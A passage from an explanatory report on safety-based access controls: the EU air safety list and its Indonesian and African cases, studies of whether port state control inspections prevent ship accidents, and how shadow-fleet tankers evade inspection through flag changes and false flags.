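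The total has fallen from 169 in January, a figure reported in Euro Weekly News' *Flying abroad in 2026* (2026). In June the Commission removed all Kyrgyz airlines after 20 years on the list and added only Air Express Algeria. ch-aviation's *EU lifts ban on Kyrgyz carriers, adds Air Express Algeria* (2026) reported that Kyrgyzstan had suspended the certificates of five airlines as part of its effort to end the ban, leaving seven, so not every Kyrgyz airline necessarily became safer. Having fewer airlines to supervise presumably also made the authority's job easier.

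The Commission must be satisfied that the original deficiencies have been corrected and that no other reason for a ban remains before it removes an airline from the ban list. It can consider proof that the corrections will last, documents showing that the airline has been recertified, and evidence that the airline's home authority inspects effectively and enforces the rules. New legislation alone would be weak evidence under these criteria.

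### Indonesia, 2007 to 2018

The EU banned all 51 Indonesian airlines from 6 July 2007, although none was flying to Europe, according to Travel Weekly's *EU bans airlines on safety grounds* (2007). The Jakarta Post (2008) reported that the ban followed four deadly crashes. The worst crash that year was the loss of an Adam Air Boeing 737 on 1 January. In March, a Garuda Indonesia 737 crashed at Yogyakarta, killing 21 passengers. Air Cargo News' *Garuda off EU blacklist announces expansion* (2009) also linked the ban to an ICAO report.

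In April 2008 the Commission kept the ban in full. It wanted the Indonesian authority to show that it had completed its corrective actions, not just promised or planned them. It also found that Garuda, the national carrier, had not done enough.

In July 2009 the Commission took the Indonesian airlines Garuda, Airfast, Mandala and Premiair off the banned list. It recognised "significant improvements" by the Indonesian authority, and gave as its reason that the authority ensured that these four met international standards. The Commission seems to have accepted that the authority could supervise them properly, but not yet all the others.

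The Commission removed all remaining Indonesian airlines from the list on 14 June 2018, having previously removed only seven, according to AIN's *EU Removes All Indonesian Carriers from Airline Blacklist* (2018). The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS (2018), said the decision followed the unanimous opinion of the member states' experts, who had assessed Indonesia against international standards. In the announcement, the EU cited further safety improvements but did not list the evidence for them. The EU adopted its current, more detailed criteria for removal in a December 2022 amendment.

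Under an American-style country rating, Garuda would have had to wait until the Indonesian authority met the standards as a whole. Under the EU system it waited two years, while most Indonesian airlines waited almost eleven. Judging airlines individually is fairer to a sound airline and gives it a reason to improve even if its government is slow. It can also make sense for safety, because an authority with only a few good inspectors may be able to oversee four airlines properly but not fifty.

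However, the exemption leaves a sound airline under a regulator that the EU still considers weak. The FAA's worry also applies here, because such a regulator may not notice if the airline starts to neglect maintenance. Ramp inspections and EASA's regular reviews now give the EU some protection. Exemptions may also weaken the pressure for reform, since a country's most influential airline has less reason to lobby for a better regulator once it can fly to Europe.

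### African objections

The EU bans all or nearly all of the airlines of 16 countries, most of which are in Africa. African governments and airlines, including through the African Airlines Association, have long complained that the list names many carriers that do not fly to Europe and have no plans to do so. They argue that banning these carriers keeps no dangerous aircraft out of European airspace, but damages the carriers' reputations and sends their passengers to European competitors.

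The rules on passengers' rights make this damage plausible. If a journey starts in the EU and includes a connecting flight within Africa on an airline that the EU has since banned, the passenger can refuse that flight and claim a refund or another route. Travel companies therefore have a reason to avoid listed airlines even on routes far from Europe. In a survey published with the June 2026 update, only 8% of Europeans said they would go ahead with a booking on a listed airline (European Commission, *Commission updates EU Air Safety List*, 2026). But only 12% said they check the list before flying, so the effect probably depends more on travel companies than on passengers checking it.

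According to The Local's *Which airlines are banned in the European Union and why* (2026), the Commission lists these airlines deliberately, to warn people travelling outside the EU. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that the bans protect no one, because Europeans also take domestic flights in Africa and Asia. The Commission also argues in its *EU Air Safety List* that countries under scrutiny tend to improve their oversight to keep their airlines off the list. That may be true, but improvement can take a decade or two once a country is on the list, as it did in Indonesia and Kyrgyzstan.

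Neither reply is much help to a well-run domestic airline with a weak regulator. It could in principle get off the list as Garuda did, but an airline under a full ban must pass an EASA audit to get an authorisation, and EASA will not send auditors where they would be at risk. The airline must also show, if asked, that it intends to keep flying to the EU under its authorisation. A careful airline that flies only within a country at war may therefore have no practical way to get off the list.

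## Whether access conditions have made ships and aircraft safer

Port and aviation authorities keep careful counts of their inspections, detentions, downgrades and bans, but these counts only measure how active the authorities are. To find out whether the regimes prevent accidents, researchers have to estimate how many more ships would have sunk, or aircraft crashed, without them. They have tried this several times for ships, with mixed results, but much less for aircraft.

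### Why simple comparisons mislead

Comparing the accident rates of inspected and uninspected ships can be misleading, because inspectors look for ships that are likely to have problems, so the ships they board are more dangerous to begin with. In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 ships, 100 are neglected and have a 6% chance of an accident each year, while the other 900 have a 1% chance. Inspectors board 80 of the neglected ships and 120 of the others, and each inspection cuts a ship's risk by a third. The inspected ships would then have an accident rate of 2%, and the uninspected ones about 1.1%. Inspections would appear to cause accidents, even though they prevented two of the fifteen that would otherwise have happened that year.

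*Analysis of the Maritime Inspection Regimes* (Knapp and Franses, 2006) combined about 183,000 port inspections with records of 11,700 casualties, the industry's term for accidents to ships. It found that inspecting a ship very often did not necessarily lower its probability of a casualty and could even raise it. Constant inspections may tire a crew or take time away from maintenance. But the same result could appear because inspectors choose riskier ships more often.

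Comparing accident rates before and after a regime starts has a different weakness, because shipping has been getting safer for many reasons. *Shipping inspections, detentions, and incidents* (Heij and Knapp, 2019) reports 2.4 serious or very serious incidents per 100 ships in its data each year from 2010 to 2014, and 1.6 per 100 in 2017. Port inspections went on throughout, so they cannot explain the fall by themselves unless they became much more effective. Better navigation equipment and newer ships probably account for some of it.

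A region can also become safer because bad operators leave it. If a ban pushes an unsafe freighter from the Baltic to West Africa, European accident figures improve even though the freighter is as dangerous as before. The ban still protects Europeans, which is part of its purpose. But a study that covers only European waters would count the ship's departure as an improvement in safety.

The most convincing test would be to select ships for inspection at random, follow the inspected and uninspected ships wherever they sailed, and count accidents instead of faults. Few port authorities would let a visibly unsafe ship leave uninspected for an experiment, so researchers use statistical models to compare ships of similar age, type, size and flag. These models can adjust only for factors recorded in the database. An inspector may choose a ship for reasons the model does not include, such as rust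 visible from the quay or the master's bad reputation.

### Faults at the next inspection

The clearest positive result is evidence that ships are repaired between inspections. Cariou, Mejia and Wolff (2008), in *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections*, studied 4,080 observations from the Swedish Maritime Administration for 1996 to 2001. In the 874 cases where they could compare an inspection with a later one of the same ship, the number of deficiencies fell by 63% from one inspection to the next.

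This is a large effect, and the simplest explanation is that owners fixed the faults inspectors had found. But some of the fall could have happened anyway. Authorities tend to return sooner to ships with many faults, so repeat inspections include a disproportionate number of ships whose first result was unusually bad, and their next result is often more ordinary. Owners who did not want to make repairs could also have kept their ships away from Sweden, leaving the ships of more cooperative owners in the sample.

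Deficiencies can also fall on individual ships without the whole fleet improving. *Vessels at risk and the effectiveness of Port State Control inspections* (Mejia, Cariou and Wolff, 2010) covers 42,071 inspections in the Indian Ocean region. The average number of deficiencies rose from 2.3 per inspection in 2002 to a peak of 3.4 in 2008, and the detention rate rose from 5.6% to 10.0%. Ships may have become worse, different ships may have been visiting, or inspectors may have become stricter.

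Deficiency counts depend partly on what inspectors look for. In the Indian Ocean data, a deficiency recorded in Australia was 9 percentage points more likely to concern safety and fire appliances than one recorded in the region's smaller inspecting countries, after adjusting for the ship's age, type and flag. The researchers suggested that national authorities had different priorities. An owner who knows those priorities could improve a ship's record more than its safety by repairing only the items likely to be checked.

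Mejia and colleagues wrote that port inspections had played a major role in the general fall in accidents, but they did not test this. They gave good reasons why it is hard to test: accident records are poor, researchers can seldom link the cause of an accident to an earlier inspection report, and nobody records the accidents that an inspection prevented.

### Accidents and costs avoided

*Estimated incident cost savings in shipping due to inspections* (Knapp, Bijwaard and Heij, 2011) estimates that a port state control inspection saves an average of $70,000 to $190,000 in accident costs, depending on the type of ship. The study combined data on more than half a million ship arrivals with insurance values for the hull and machinery, the cargo, and liability to third parties and for pollution.

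A small reduction in risk can be worth this much. If a ship and its liabilities are insured for $50 million, lowering the chance of a total loss by a tenth of a percentage point saves $50,000 on average. The median saving was much lower than the mean, at $20,000 to $45,000, so a minority of inspections produced a large share of the benefit. Savings were higher for older and larger ships, and for ships whose flag or classification society was undefined in the data. This supports concentrating inspections on certain ships, although a large ship can yield a large saving just because there is more to lose.

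Heij, Bijwaard and Knapp (2011) studied over 400,000 arrivals from 2002 to 2007 and found that authorities could make ships considerably safer by taking accident risk more explicitly into account when choosing which ships to inspect.

Knapp (2020), in *Quantification and analysis of risk exposure in the maritime industry*, made an even larger estimate, that inspections each year avert accident costs equal to 25% to 40% of the total monetary value at risk in world shipping. She also estimated that these averted costs fell by 6% to 11% in 2020, when the pandemic reduced the number of inspections.

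The pandemic was closer than usual to a natural experiment, because inspections fell for reasons unrelated to the condition of the ships. In the Asia-Pacific region they fell by 38%, from 31,372 in 2019 to 19,416 in 2020, according to the Tokyo MOU's *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2025*. However, Knapp's estimate seems to be calculated from the presumed benefit of inspections and the smaller number carried out, not from a count of extra accidents.

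The Asian figures are weak evidence that ships deteriorated. Inspectors found about 2.3 deficiencies per inspection in 2019, 1.8 in both 2020 and 2021, and 2.5 in 2023, when the number of inspections had almost returned to its earlier level. Neglect may have built up while fewer officials were boarding ships. But the pandemic also delayed repairs and kept exhausted crews at sea, which could have had the same effect, and inspectors may have found fewer deficiencies in 2020 and 2021 because they were less thorough.

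### Ships that get detained and ships that have accidents

Heij and Knapp's 2019 study, the most awkward for port authorities, tested across the world fleet whether ships likely to be detained are also likely to have accidents. Most inspection regimes assume they are, so they choose ships partly by their past detentions and ignore past accidents.

The researchers used records of 8,874 serious incidents and 6,458 detentions from 2010 to 2014 to build formulas that estimate a ship's probability of each from its characteristics. They then applied the formulas to 71,655 ships as they stood in December 2017, and ranked the ships by risk of detention and separately by risk of a serious incident. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.002, or practically zero. Older and smaller ships were more likely to be detained, while newer and larger ships were more likely to have a serious incident.

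The researchers then looked at what happened in the first three months of 2018, when 173 of the ships had serious incidents.

| How ships were ranked | Incident rate, lowest-risk fifth | Incident rate, highest-risk fifth | Ships with incidents among the top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| By risk of detention | 0.26% | 0.21% | 30 |
| By risk of a serious incident | 0.14% | 0.33% | 48 |
| By the lower of the two ranks | 0.13% | 0.33% | 47 |
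| At random | – | – | 35 (expected) |

Inspecting the fifth of the fleet most likely to be detained would therefore have reached slightly fewer of the ships about to have an accident than inspecting a fifth chosen at random. The numbers are small, and the difference between 30 and 35 could easily be due to chance. The advantage of ranking ships by their risk of a serious incident is less likely to be.

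This could mean that inspectors concentrate on the wrong ships. It could also mean that inspections work, because the repairs inspectors require may prevent accidents on ships in poor condition. The data give only limited support to the second explanation, since inspectors boarded 8.6% of the ships in the highest fifth for detention risk that quarter, compared with 20% in the lowest fifth. Presumably many of the high-risk ships seldom visit ports where inspections are common.

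The researchers counted incidents per ship per year, which doesn't account for how much time each ship spends at sea. A large container ship that is almost always at sea has more chances of an accident than a small freighter that spends weeks in port, so the freighter could be more dangerous per mile and still have fewer incidents.

Heij and Knapp also found that, among otherwise similar ships, past incidents helped to predict serious incidents, but past inspections and detentions did not. This need not contradict the large savings that Knapp and Heij had estimated with Bijwaard in 2011. If inspectors choose ships that are worse than their records suggest, the benefit of inspection could be offset by those ships' higher initial risk. The 2019 result is therefore weak evidence against the value of inspections, but much stronger evidence against using detentions alone to choose which ships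 to inspect.

Deficiencies may be a better guide than detentions to a ship's risk of an incident. *Exploring Key Factors for Long-Term Vessel Incident Risk Prediction* (2024) used machine learning to sort ships by this risk, and found that ships with more deficiencies over the previous two to four years were more likely to be in the high-risk group. The model also took into account the average number of deficiencies across the other ships of the same company, much as the Paris authorities do in their company ratings. The paper concludes that better inspections and enforcement could significantly improve safety. The prediction alone does not show this, because a neglectful owner could cause both the deficiencies and the accidents, in which case fixing the deficiencies might not prevent the accidents.

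### What detention rates say about safety

The Tokyo MOU's annual reports have treated both falling and rising detention rates as good signs. The *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2018* (2019) said that the continued fall in detentions "demonstrates the effectiveness of the work of the MOU". Detentions rose the next year, and the foreword to the *Annual Report 2019* (2020) attributed the increase to better selection of ships and called it encouraging.

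Each explanation could be right for its year, but if both a rise and a fall in the detention rate count as success, the rate cannot show whether the regime works.

In the *Annual Report on Port State Control in the Asia-Pacific Region 2024*, the Tokyo MOU authorities welcomed a fall in the detention rate. But they also noted that the number of "under-performing" ships, those detained at least three times in twelve months, had nearly doubled, and they concluded that the condition of ships in the region was getting worse.

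The detention rate has also moved too sharply to be a good measure of danger at sea. It fell from 3.67% in 2015 to 2.31% in 2021, rose to 4.32% in 2023, and was 3.53% in 2025. The region's ships are unlikely to have become almost twice as dangerous between 2021 and 2023. Changes in who was inspecting, and which ships they could reach during the pandemic, more likely explain much of the swing.

None of the charts and tables in the 2025 report covers accidents, so they can't show whether casualties have fallen in step with detention rates. Even a close match would prove little, because any two series that both decline over a decade will be correlated, whether or not one affects the other. In Heij and Knapp's data, for example, both the incident rate and the detention rate were lower in 2017 than in 2010–2014. But they explained that the earlier detention figures came from a smaller group of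 regimes, so the apparent fall in detentions was partly due to a change in the data.

### Mitchell's comparison of two oil-pollution rules

In 1994, the political scientist Ronald Mitchell avoided much of the selection problem by comparing two rules instead of two groups of ships. Both rules applied to the same industry and were meant to stop oil tankers from deliberately discharging oil at sea. Tanker crews widely broke one rule, while owners almost universally obeyed the other.

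Tankers made these discharges routinely. *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean* (Mitchell, 1995) explains that after delivering its cargo, a tanker would fill some of its empty tanks with seawater as ballast and wash out others. The water mixed with the oil left on the tank walls, and the crew pumped the mixture overboard before the next port. About 0.4% of the cargo remained in the tanks, which for an average tanker came to some 400 tons of oil on each voyage.

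The first rules limited the discharges. A 1954 convention restricted them near coasts, and amendments agreed in 1969 capped the total for a voyage at one part in 15,000 of the ship's cargo capacity. A tanker carrying 100,000 tons could then discharge less than 7 tons of oil instead of 400. Crews could meet the limit by letting the oil and water separate, pumping out the cleaner water from below and loading the next cargo on top of the remaining oil. This took time and care on every voyage, and the crews often gained little from the oil they saved.

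The second approach was to require equipment. A 1978 protocol required large new crude oil tankers to have segregated ballast tanks, which never carry oil and so keep the ballast water clean. They also needed a system for washing their cargo tanks with crude oil, which loosens the residue and lets the crew pump it ashore with the cargo. Large existing crude tankers had to have one or the other. By the early 1990s, well over 90% of the tankers covered had the required equipment.

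The difference is striking because the equipment was often the more expensive way to comply. Crude oil washing could save enough oil to cover its cost, so owners may have adopted it partly out of self-interest. Owners also installed segregated ballast tanks, which are a better test because they made ships more expensive and took up space that could have held cargo.

This is largely because inspectors can see a ship's equipment more easily than its discharges at sea. A tanker could discharge oil at night, hundreds of miles from land, and leave a slick that no one could trace to it. Officials who did find a slick had to measure it and prove where it came from. But an extra set of ballast tanks is there whenever the ship is in port, and an inspector can check for it without knowing what the crew did at sea.

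Certification prevented most owners from breaking the equipment rule. An owner who wanted a tanker without the required tanks needed a shipyard to build it, a classification society to certify it and an insurer to cover it. These companies had little to gain from helping and could lose their reputation or their business. By contrast, a tanker's crew could open a valve and discharge oil at sea without anyone else's help. Mitchell (1994) attributed the success to a system that "coerced compliance by preventing most violations" and took advantage of existing differences in what governments and companies wanted and were able to do.

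Detention gave port states a penalty they could impose themselves. Previously, when a ship made an illegal discharge on the high seas, they could usually only send evidence to the flag state, which might do nothing or impose a small fine. Under the newer rules, they could hold a tanker that lacked the required equipment or certificate. For a large tanker, even a short delay could cost more than the fine. A few governments willing to detain tankers were enough to influence most of the fleet, because few owners would order a ship that could not call at the main oil-importing countries without risking detention.

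The comparison is more persuasive evidence for port enforcement than the trends in detention rates, because it holds many other influences constant, including the owners, the flag states and the seas in which the ships sailed. It still has weaknesses. The equipment rules came later, when the public cared more about pollution and the United States was threatening to impose its own requirements. Installing equipment also does not guarantee less pollution, since a crew can still pump out oily water from the engine room.

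Port enforcement seems weakest against what people do after the ship has left port. An inspector can see in port that a ship lacks a ballast tank, but can't see a later discharge at sea. Many causes of accidents are also things people do during the voyage. In their 2018 report, the Tokyo MOU authorities said that more than 70% of marine accidents had been linked to human elements, and that they were moving away from a focus on hardware.

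Heij and Knapp's counts of accident types show a similar pattern. Collisions made up 24% of serious incidents from 2010 to 2014, and groundings under power another 20%. Both depend heavily on how the crew plans the voyage and manages the bridge. Fires and explosions made up only 11%, yet fire safety is the largest category of deficiencies in both the Paris and Tokyo regions. Fire inspections may be one reason why fires are less common. But an inspector can test a fire pump in a few minutes, and it is much harder to check how well an officer makes decisions when tired.

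### Accidents, traffic and reform in aviation

There is little rigorous research on whether the American ratings and the European bans reduced accidents, though regulators can point to governments that changed their laws or hired inspectors.

The effect of downgrades on airline safety is hard to measure, partly because airline crashes are rare. Suppose researchers followed 20 downgraded countries for three years each, and each country would normally have one fatal airline accident every five years. They would expect 12 accidents. If the downgrades prevented a quarter of them, there would be about nine, but chance alone could easily move the number by three or four. Ship researchers had nearly 9,000 serious incidents to analyze.

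The timing of decisions makes comparisons harder. The EU banned Indonesia's airlines in 2007, after a series of deadly crashes. A country that has just had an exceptionally bad year will probably have a better one next, whether or not anyone bans its airlines. Accidents after a ban ends are also hard to interpret. In October 2018, four months after the EU cleared the last Indonesian airlines, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed near Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Investigators found maintenance failings but also blamed the design of Boeing's flight-control software, so the accident alone does not prove that the EU lifted the ban too soon.

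A ban can protect European passengers even if it never improves the airline, because they no longer fly on it to or from Europe. How much it protects them depends on how dangerous the airline was and which airline they use instead. Bans on airlines that never flew to Europe do not have this direct benefit.

The effect of a Category 2 rating on traffic is easier to infer from the rules than to measure in the data. When the rating stops a country's airlines from adding US services, passengers may switch to other airlines, so the affected airlines could lose a lot of business while the total number of travellers barely changes. During Mexico's downgrade, traffic was recovering from the pandemic almost everywhere, so comparing passenger numbers before and after would reveal little about the rating's effect.

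The best evidence concerns whether access conditions lead governments to reform. Mexico changed its aviation law days before the United States downgraded its safety rating, and again before it regained that rating, which is hard to explain without American pressure. Thailand's case is less clear because it had already replaced its regulator before the American downgrade. Access conditions seem able to prompt governments to act, but it is much less certain that the reforms last, or how many accidents they prevent.

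### Enforcement in other treaties

Studies of other treaties give some idea of whether enforcement generally helps. Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* summarises a review they published with colleagues in 2022. The team searched for every quantitative study of the effects of treaties among more than two countries and found 224. Only 82 gave enough detail to combine their results statistically. These 82 studies covered 53 treaties, one of the researchers told Nautilus for its article *Do International Treaties Work*.

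Trade and finance treaties consistently achieved what they were meant to. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, security and maritime issues had no measurable effect on average, and a few may have done harm. Outside trade and finance, enforcement mechanisms, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, were the only design choice that seemed likely to make treaties more effective. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference.

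This fits Mitchell's findings fairly well. Being able to see whether a tanker had the required ballast tanks mattered because ports could detain ships without them. It might have achieved much less if ports had not had that power.

But the review is only weak evidence that enforcement causes treaties to succeed. It covers only 53 treaties across six fields, and its test of enforcement left out those on trade and finance. Only some of the remaining treaties had penalties, so a few unusual ones could have determined the result. Governments also choose which treaties to enforce, and they may accept penalties mainly where they already expect to comply. If so, those treaties would have worked well without penalties.

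The same doubt applies to the success of trade treaties. The review did not establish whether they work because of their penalties or because each government wants access to the others' markets and knows it could lose that access by cheating. The second explanation would be encouraging for port and airspace controls, which also withhold something the other side wants.

The poor result for maritime treaties does not mean that port inspections fail. Poirier and Hoffman noted that many treaties either had not worked or had not been studied rigorously enough to show that they had. They also defined enforcement as penalties on countries, whereas when a port detains a ship, the owner pays. Under that definition, a convention that depends on port inspections might count as having no enforcement.

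## How ships escape inspection

Port inspections work only if the ship comes into port and the inspectors know its history. Some owners who do not want to pay for repairs try to hide a ship's bad record by changing its flag or classification society, or by claiming a flag that no government has granted. Others send the ship to ports with more lenient inspectors, or keep it out of strict ports altogether. Owners of tankers carrying sanctioned oil often do several of these things at once.

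### Changing flag or classification society

A ship's flag and recognised organisation both affect its risk profile, so an owner may benefit from changing them. Cariou and Wolff (2011), in *Do Port State Control Inspections Influence Flag- and Class-hopping Phenomena in Shipping?*, studied this behaviour using six years of inspection data on 7,500 ships. They used bivariate probit models, which estimate two linked yes-or-no outcomes together, such as whether a ship changes its flag and whether it changes its classification society. These changes were more likely among ships in relatively poor condition and ships that had made them before.

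Owners who wanted to avoid inspections would produce this pattern, but so would other causes. Neglected ships are often old ones that are sold, and a buyer may prefer a different register for tax or cost reasons. A strict classification society may also expel a ship whose owner refuses to repair it.

Changing flag does not erase a ship's record, because the ship keeps its IMO number for life, even if its name or owner also changes. Companies and registered owners have permanent numbers too, and both numbering schemes are mandatory under the main treaty on safety at sea, according to IMO's *Registration of ships and fraudulent registration matters*. The Paris authorities can therefore match a renamed ship to its old detentions and link its company to the rest of the fleet.

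Suppose a 20-year-old bulk carrier has a Cameroonian flag, a low-rated recognised organisation, a low-rated company and two recent detentions. Under the Paris system it has nine points, and a ship with five or more is high risk. Moving it to the flag of Equatorial Guinea, which has had too few inspections to appear on any Paris list, removes two points. Switching to a higher-rated recognised organisation removes one more, but the ship is still high risk with six. To reach standard risk, the owner must also move the ship to a company with a better rating, which brings it down to four points.

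An owner can escape a company's bad record by setting up a new company with a new number, although the ship's own detentions still count towards a ban.

Flag changes have become especially common among ships under sanctions. *Flag hopping hits unprecedented levels among sanctioned fleet* (2025), in the shipping newspaper Lloyd's List, reported that 36% of the ships sanctioned in 2025 had already changed flag. The average time before the first change had fallen from 85 days to 45. These figures may overstate the fall, because an analysis made during the year can include only the ships that changed flag quickly.

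Some tankers change flags repeatedly. The *Russian Shadow Fleet Tracker* (2026) from KSE Institute, a Ukrainian research institute, counted 41 tankers that had carried Russian oil under the flag of Equatorial Guinea since December 2025. Twenty had switched from Cameroon or Sierra Leone, and 12 of the 41 had already left again, mainly for the Russian flag. The owners who left Cameroon probably did so because it had started to remove sanctioned tankers from its register, not because they wanted a better risk profile. The number of sanctioned tankers on Cameroon's register fell from 143 in March 2026 to 116 in June, according to *June 2026 — Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions* (2026) from the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA), a research organisation.

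An owner can also steal another ship's IMO number. Lloyd's List's *Tanker identity theft cases have risen dramatically this year* (2025) identified 46 numbers of scrapped tankers that other ships were using, up from 19 a year earlier. An inspector on board has a good chance of noticing, because a ship must have its number permanently marked on its structure and should match the design recorded for that number. Officials on the coast who only receive the ship's radio signal have much less evidence to check.

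### Moving to easier ports

An owner could also keep a neglected ship on routes where inspectors are lenient. Researchers disagree about how much inspectors differ. Knapp and Franses (2006), in *The Global View on Port State Control*, found that differences in the probability of detention came mainly from the port state and how its inspectors treated deficiencies, not necessarily from the ship's age, size, flag, class or owner.

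Cariou, Mejia and Wolff (2009), in *Evidence on target factors used for port state control inspections*, studied 26,515 inspections in the Indian Ocean region and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They found that detention rates differed between countries mainly because different ships called at their ports. The ship's age contributed 40% to the explanation of detentions, its recognised organisation 31% and the place of inspection 17%.

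Both results could be right, since Knapp and Franses compared several regional regimes while Cariou and colleagues studied only one. The Indian Ocean result also does not rule out avoidance. If owners sent their worst ships to the easiest ports, the countries would receive different ships, and the gap in detention rates would appear in the analysis as an effect of those differences. But neither study shows that owners moved ships to avoid stricter inspections.

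Avoiding strict ports has practical limits, because a ship has to go where there is cargo, and a container ship on a fixed timetable cannot easily skip a port. Shared records also make switching ports within one region less useful. Avoiding strict ports is more useful to the owner of a freighter or tanker that takes single cargoes and can leave the region.

### False flags

An owner who cannot find a willing registry may claim a flag without permission. S&P Global (2025), a data company, defines a false flag as the misuse of flag details without legal authorisation from the flag state. Some ships keep flying a flag after their registration has ended. Others get their papers from fraudsters who pose as a country's official registry on convincing websites. A ship may also broadcast false details over the Automatic Identification System, which ships use to report their identity and position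 by radio. IMO members first discussed the problem in 2017, after the Democratic Republic of the Congo reported that about 73 ships were using its flag fraudulently.

A false flag is risky in a well-run port, where an inspector can ask the supposed flag state about the ship's papers. It is more useful with officials who do not check. A falsely flagged ship is legally stateless and normally has no valid insurance, so the victims of an accident might have nobody to claim from.

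The IMO has identified 587 ships with false flags, and nearly 40 member states have reported unauthorised use of their flags, according to the shipping news site gCaptain's *EU Releases Stateless Shadow Fleet Tanker Following Landmark Indian Ocean Boarding* (2026). The count covers ships of all types. The Company of Master Mariners of Australia's *IMO counts 529 vessels flying false flags* reported the lower figure earlier in 2026, and 356 of those 529 ships had no classification society. The IMO's database marks a flag as false when the flag country confirms that the ship is not legally on its register, so more reporting by governments could explain some of the rise.

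False flags have become much rarer in the Russian oil trade. CREA's *October 2026 — Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions* (Wickenden, 2026) counted 40 falsely flagged "shadow" vessels at the end of October 2026, down from 112 a year earlier. They carried only 3% of the Russian oil that the shadow fleet delivered that month. The maritime data company Windward recorded no Russian cargo loaded on falsely flagged tankers from July to September, according to FleetLeaks' *Russia Shifts Oil Exports to Sanctioned Tankers in September* (2026). Windward counted cargoes when they were loaded and CREA when they were delivered, and the two may also disagree about which flags are false.

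### Tankers that only pass by

A ship with genuine papers can avoid European inspectors by never calling at a European port. Many tankers do this on the way from Russia's Baltic ports to India. They load in Russia, whose Paris MoU membership is suspended, then sail through the Danish straits and often the English Channel, passing the coasts of many member states without entering their ports.

The right of passage protects ships that pass through a coastal state's waters without calling at port, and poor maintenance alone seldom gives the state grounds to board them. The Paris system selects ships for inspection from those that arrive in port, so a passing tanker could have the worst possible risk profile and never be inspected in the region.

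In its report for 2025, the Paris MoU warned that its members were "increasingly confronted by shipping operating outside legitimate oversight". It said that ships passing without calling at a port created risks for navigation, seafarers and the marine environment. It also called global cooperation the best way to deal with false flags and fraudulent certificates, which implies that a regional agreement cannot solve the problem by itself.

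The shadow fleet grew after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. From that December, the G7 countries let their shipping and insurance companies handle Russian oil only if it sold below a price cap. Sellers who wanted a higher price needed tankers that did not depend on those companies. Published estimates of the fleet's size vary widely between S&P Global (2025), KSE Institute and the British government (reported in Cook, 2026, *EU Sends Warning To Russia As It Boards ‘Shadow Fleet’ Tanker*).

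| Source | Date | What the figure covers | Number of ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P Global | May 2025 | Tankers able to carry at least 27,000 tonnes that S&P places in its first two tiers, with mainstream tankers in the fourth | 940, or 17% of tankers of that size |
| British government | July 2026 | Shadow vessels, which it says carry three-quarters of Russia's sanctioned oil | More than 700 |
| KSE Institute | October 2026 | Shadow tankers that Russia used for its oil exports that month | 184 |

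These figures conflict less than they appear to. A voyage from the Baltic to Asia and back takes many weeks, so the trade needs far more tankers than it uses in any one month. S&P also considers Iranian and Venezuelan oil when it classifies tankers, and some of the ships are idle.

In October, 93% of the 184 tankers were more than 15 years old. Age is only a rough guide to danger, but European authorities have no recent inspections to show which of the old ones are sound.

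### Port bans, insurance checks and boardings

Western governments have responded by putting individual tankers on sanctions lists. The European Union bars listed ships from its ports and forbids European companies to insure or service them. The port ban has little effect on a tanker that was not going to call at an EU port, so the loss of services and customers probably matters more. In December 2025, a shipping analyst told S&P Global that a growing number of shadow tankers were idle and unable to find work as US sanctions tightened. But in October 2026, sanctioned shadow tankers still carried 60% of Russia's seaborne oil, according to Wickenden.

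Britain and several Nordic and Baltic countries also ask passing tankers for proof of insurance. A refusal can help a government decide which ships to add to its sanctions list, but it generally does not allow officials to stop the ship. Even when a tanker has a certificate, its insurer may be unable or unwilling to pay for a large spill. KSE Institute found that 78 of the shadow tankers in October, or 42%, had Russian insurance.

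Pressure on registries has had clearer results. CREA's *Russian flag refuge* (2026) reported that Barbados and Palau had removed all sanctioned shadow vessels from their registers, and that Panama had cut the number on its register by almost two-thirds since May 2025. After the EU and Britain sanctioned the company that runs the Comoros registry, registrations of shadow vessels there collapsed within months. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Major Reform of Ship Registration Process* (2026) reported that the IMO has also issued guidelines to help registries verify ships and their owners. The guidelines are not binding, so a registry that profits from lax checks can ignore them.

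Navies have started to board suspected ships at sea. Article 110 of the law of the sea convention allows a warship to board a foreign vessel on the high seas if there are reasonable grounds to suspect that the vessel has no nationality. Britain seized its first shadow tanker, the Cameroon-flagged *Smyrtos*, in the English Channel on 14 June 2026 (The Maritime Executive, *Britain Seizes its First Shadow Fleet Tanker*, 2026). By the end of August, EU naval operations had boarded six suspected tankers (Schuler, *EU Forces Board Sixth Suspected Russian Shadow Fleet Tanker*, 2026).

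A ship may sail on even after a boarding finds that it has no valid flag. The Insider's *EU forces board Russian “shadow fleet” tanker* (2026) reports that on 13 November, EU personnel in the Mediterranean confirmed that the tanker *Midag* had a false flag, then let it sail on. On 1 December, Spanish sailors on an EU mission boarded the *Soufia 1* in the Arabian Sea and found no valid flag and no cargo. It also continued its voyage. gCaptain explained that the right to check a ship's nationality does not automatically include a right to seize it for breaking sanctions. The findings may still lead to new sanctions or to action at the ship's next port. France and Britain were due to host a meeting in Paris on 4 December to consider more boardings.

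CREA credits detentions with reducing the number of false flags, and they have probably helped, since an owner who uses one now runs a real risk of losing the ship for a time. But many of the ships switched to another flag and stayed in the trade. In October 2025, 20 Russian-flagged tankers delivered 6% of the shadow fleet's Russian oil. A year later, 62 of them delivered 47%. Of the ships that joined the Russian register between January 2025 and June 2026, 56% had used at least one false flag after coming under sanctions.

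The move to the Russian flag then accelerated. Lloyd's List Intelligence counted 86 ships that switched between the start of July and early October 2026, according to FleetLeaks' *Russia Absorbs Shadow Fleet Tankers at Record Pace* (2026). A tanker with a genuine Russian registration is no longer stateless, so navies cannot board it on that ground. Shadow tankers have also sometimes had military escorts through the Channel, as the British defence think tank RUSI's *Is the Shadow Fleet Rallying ‘Round the Russian Flag?* noted.

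### Sanctions are not safety rules

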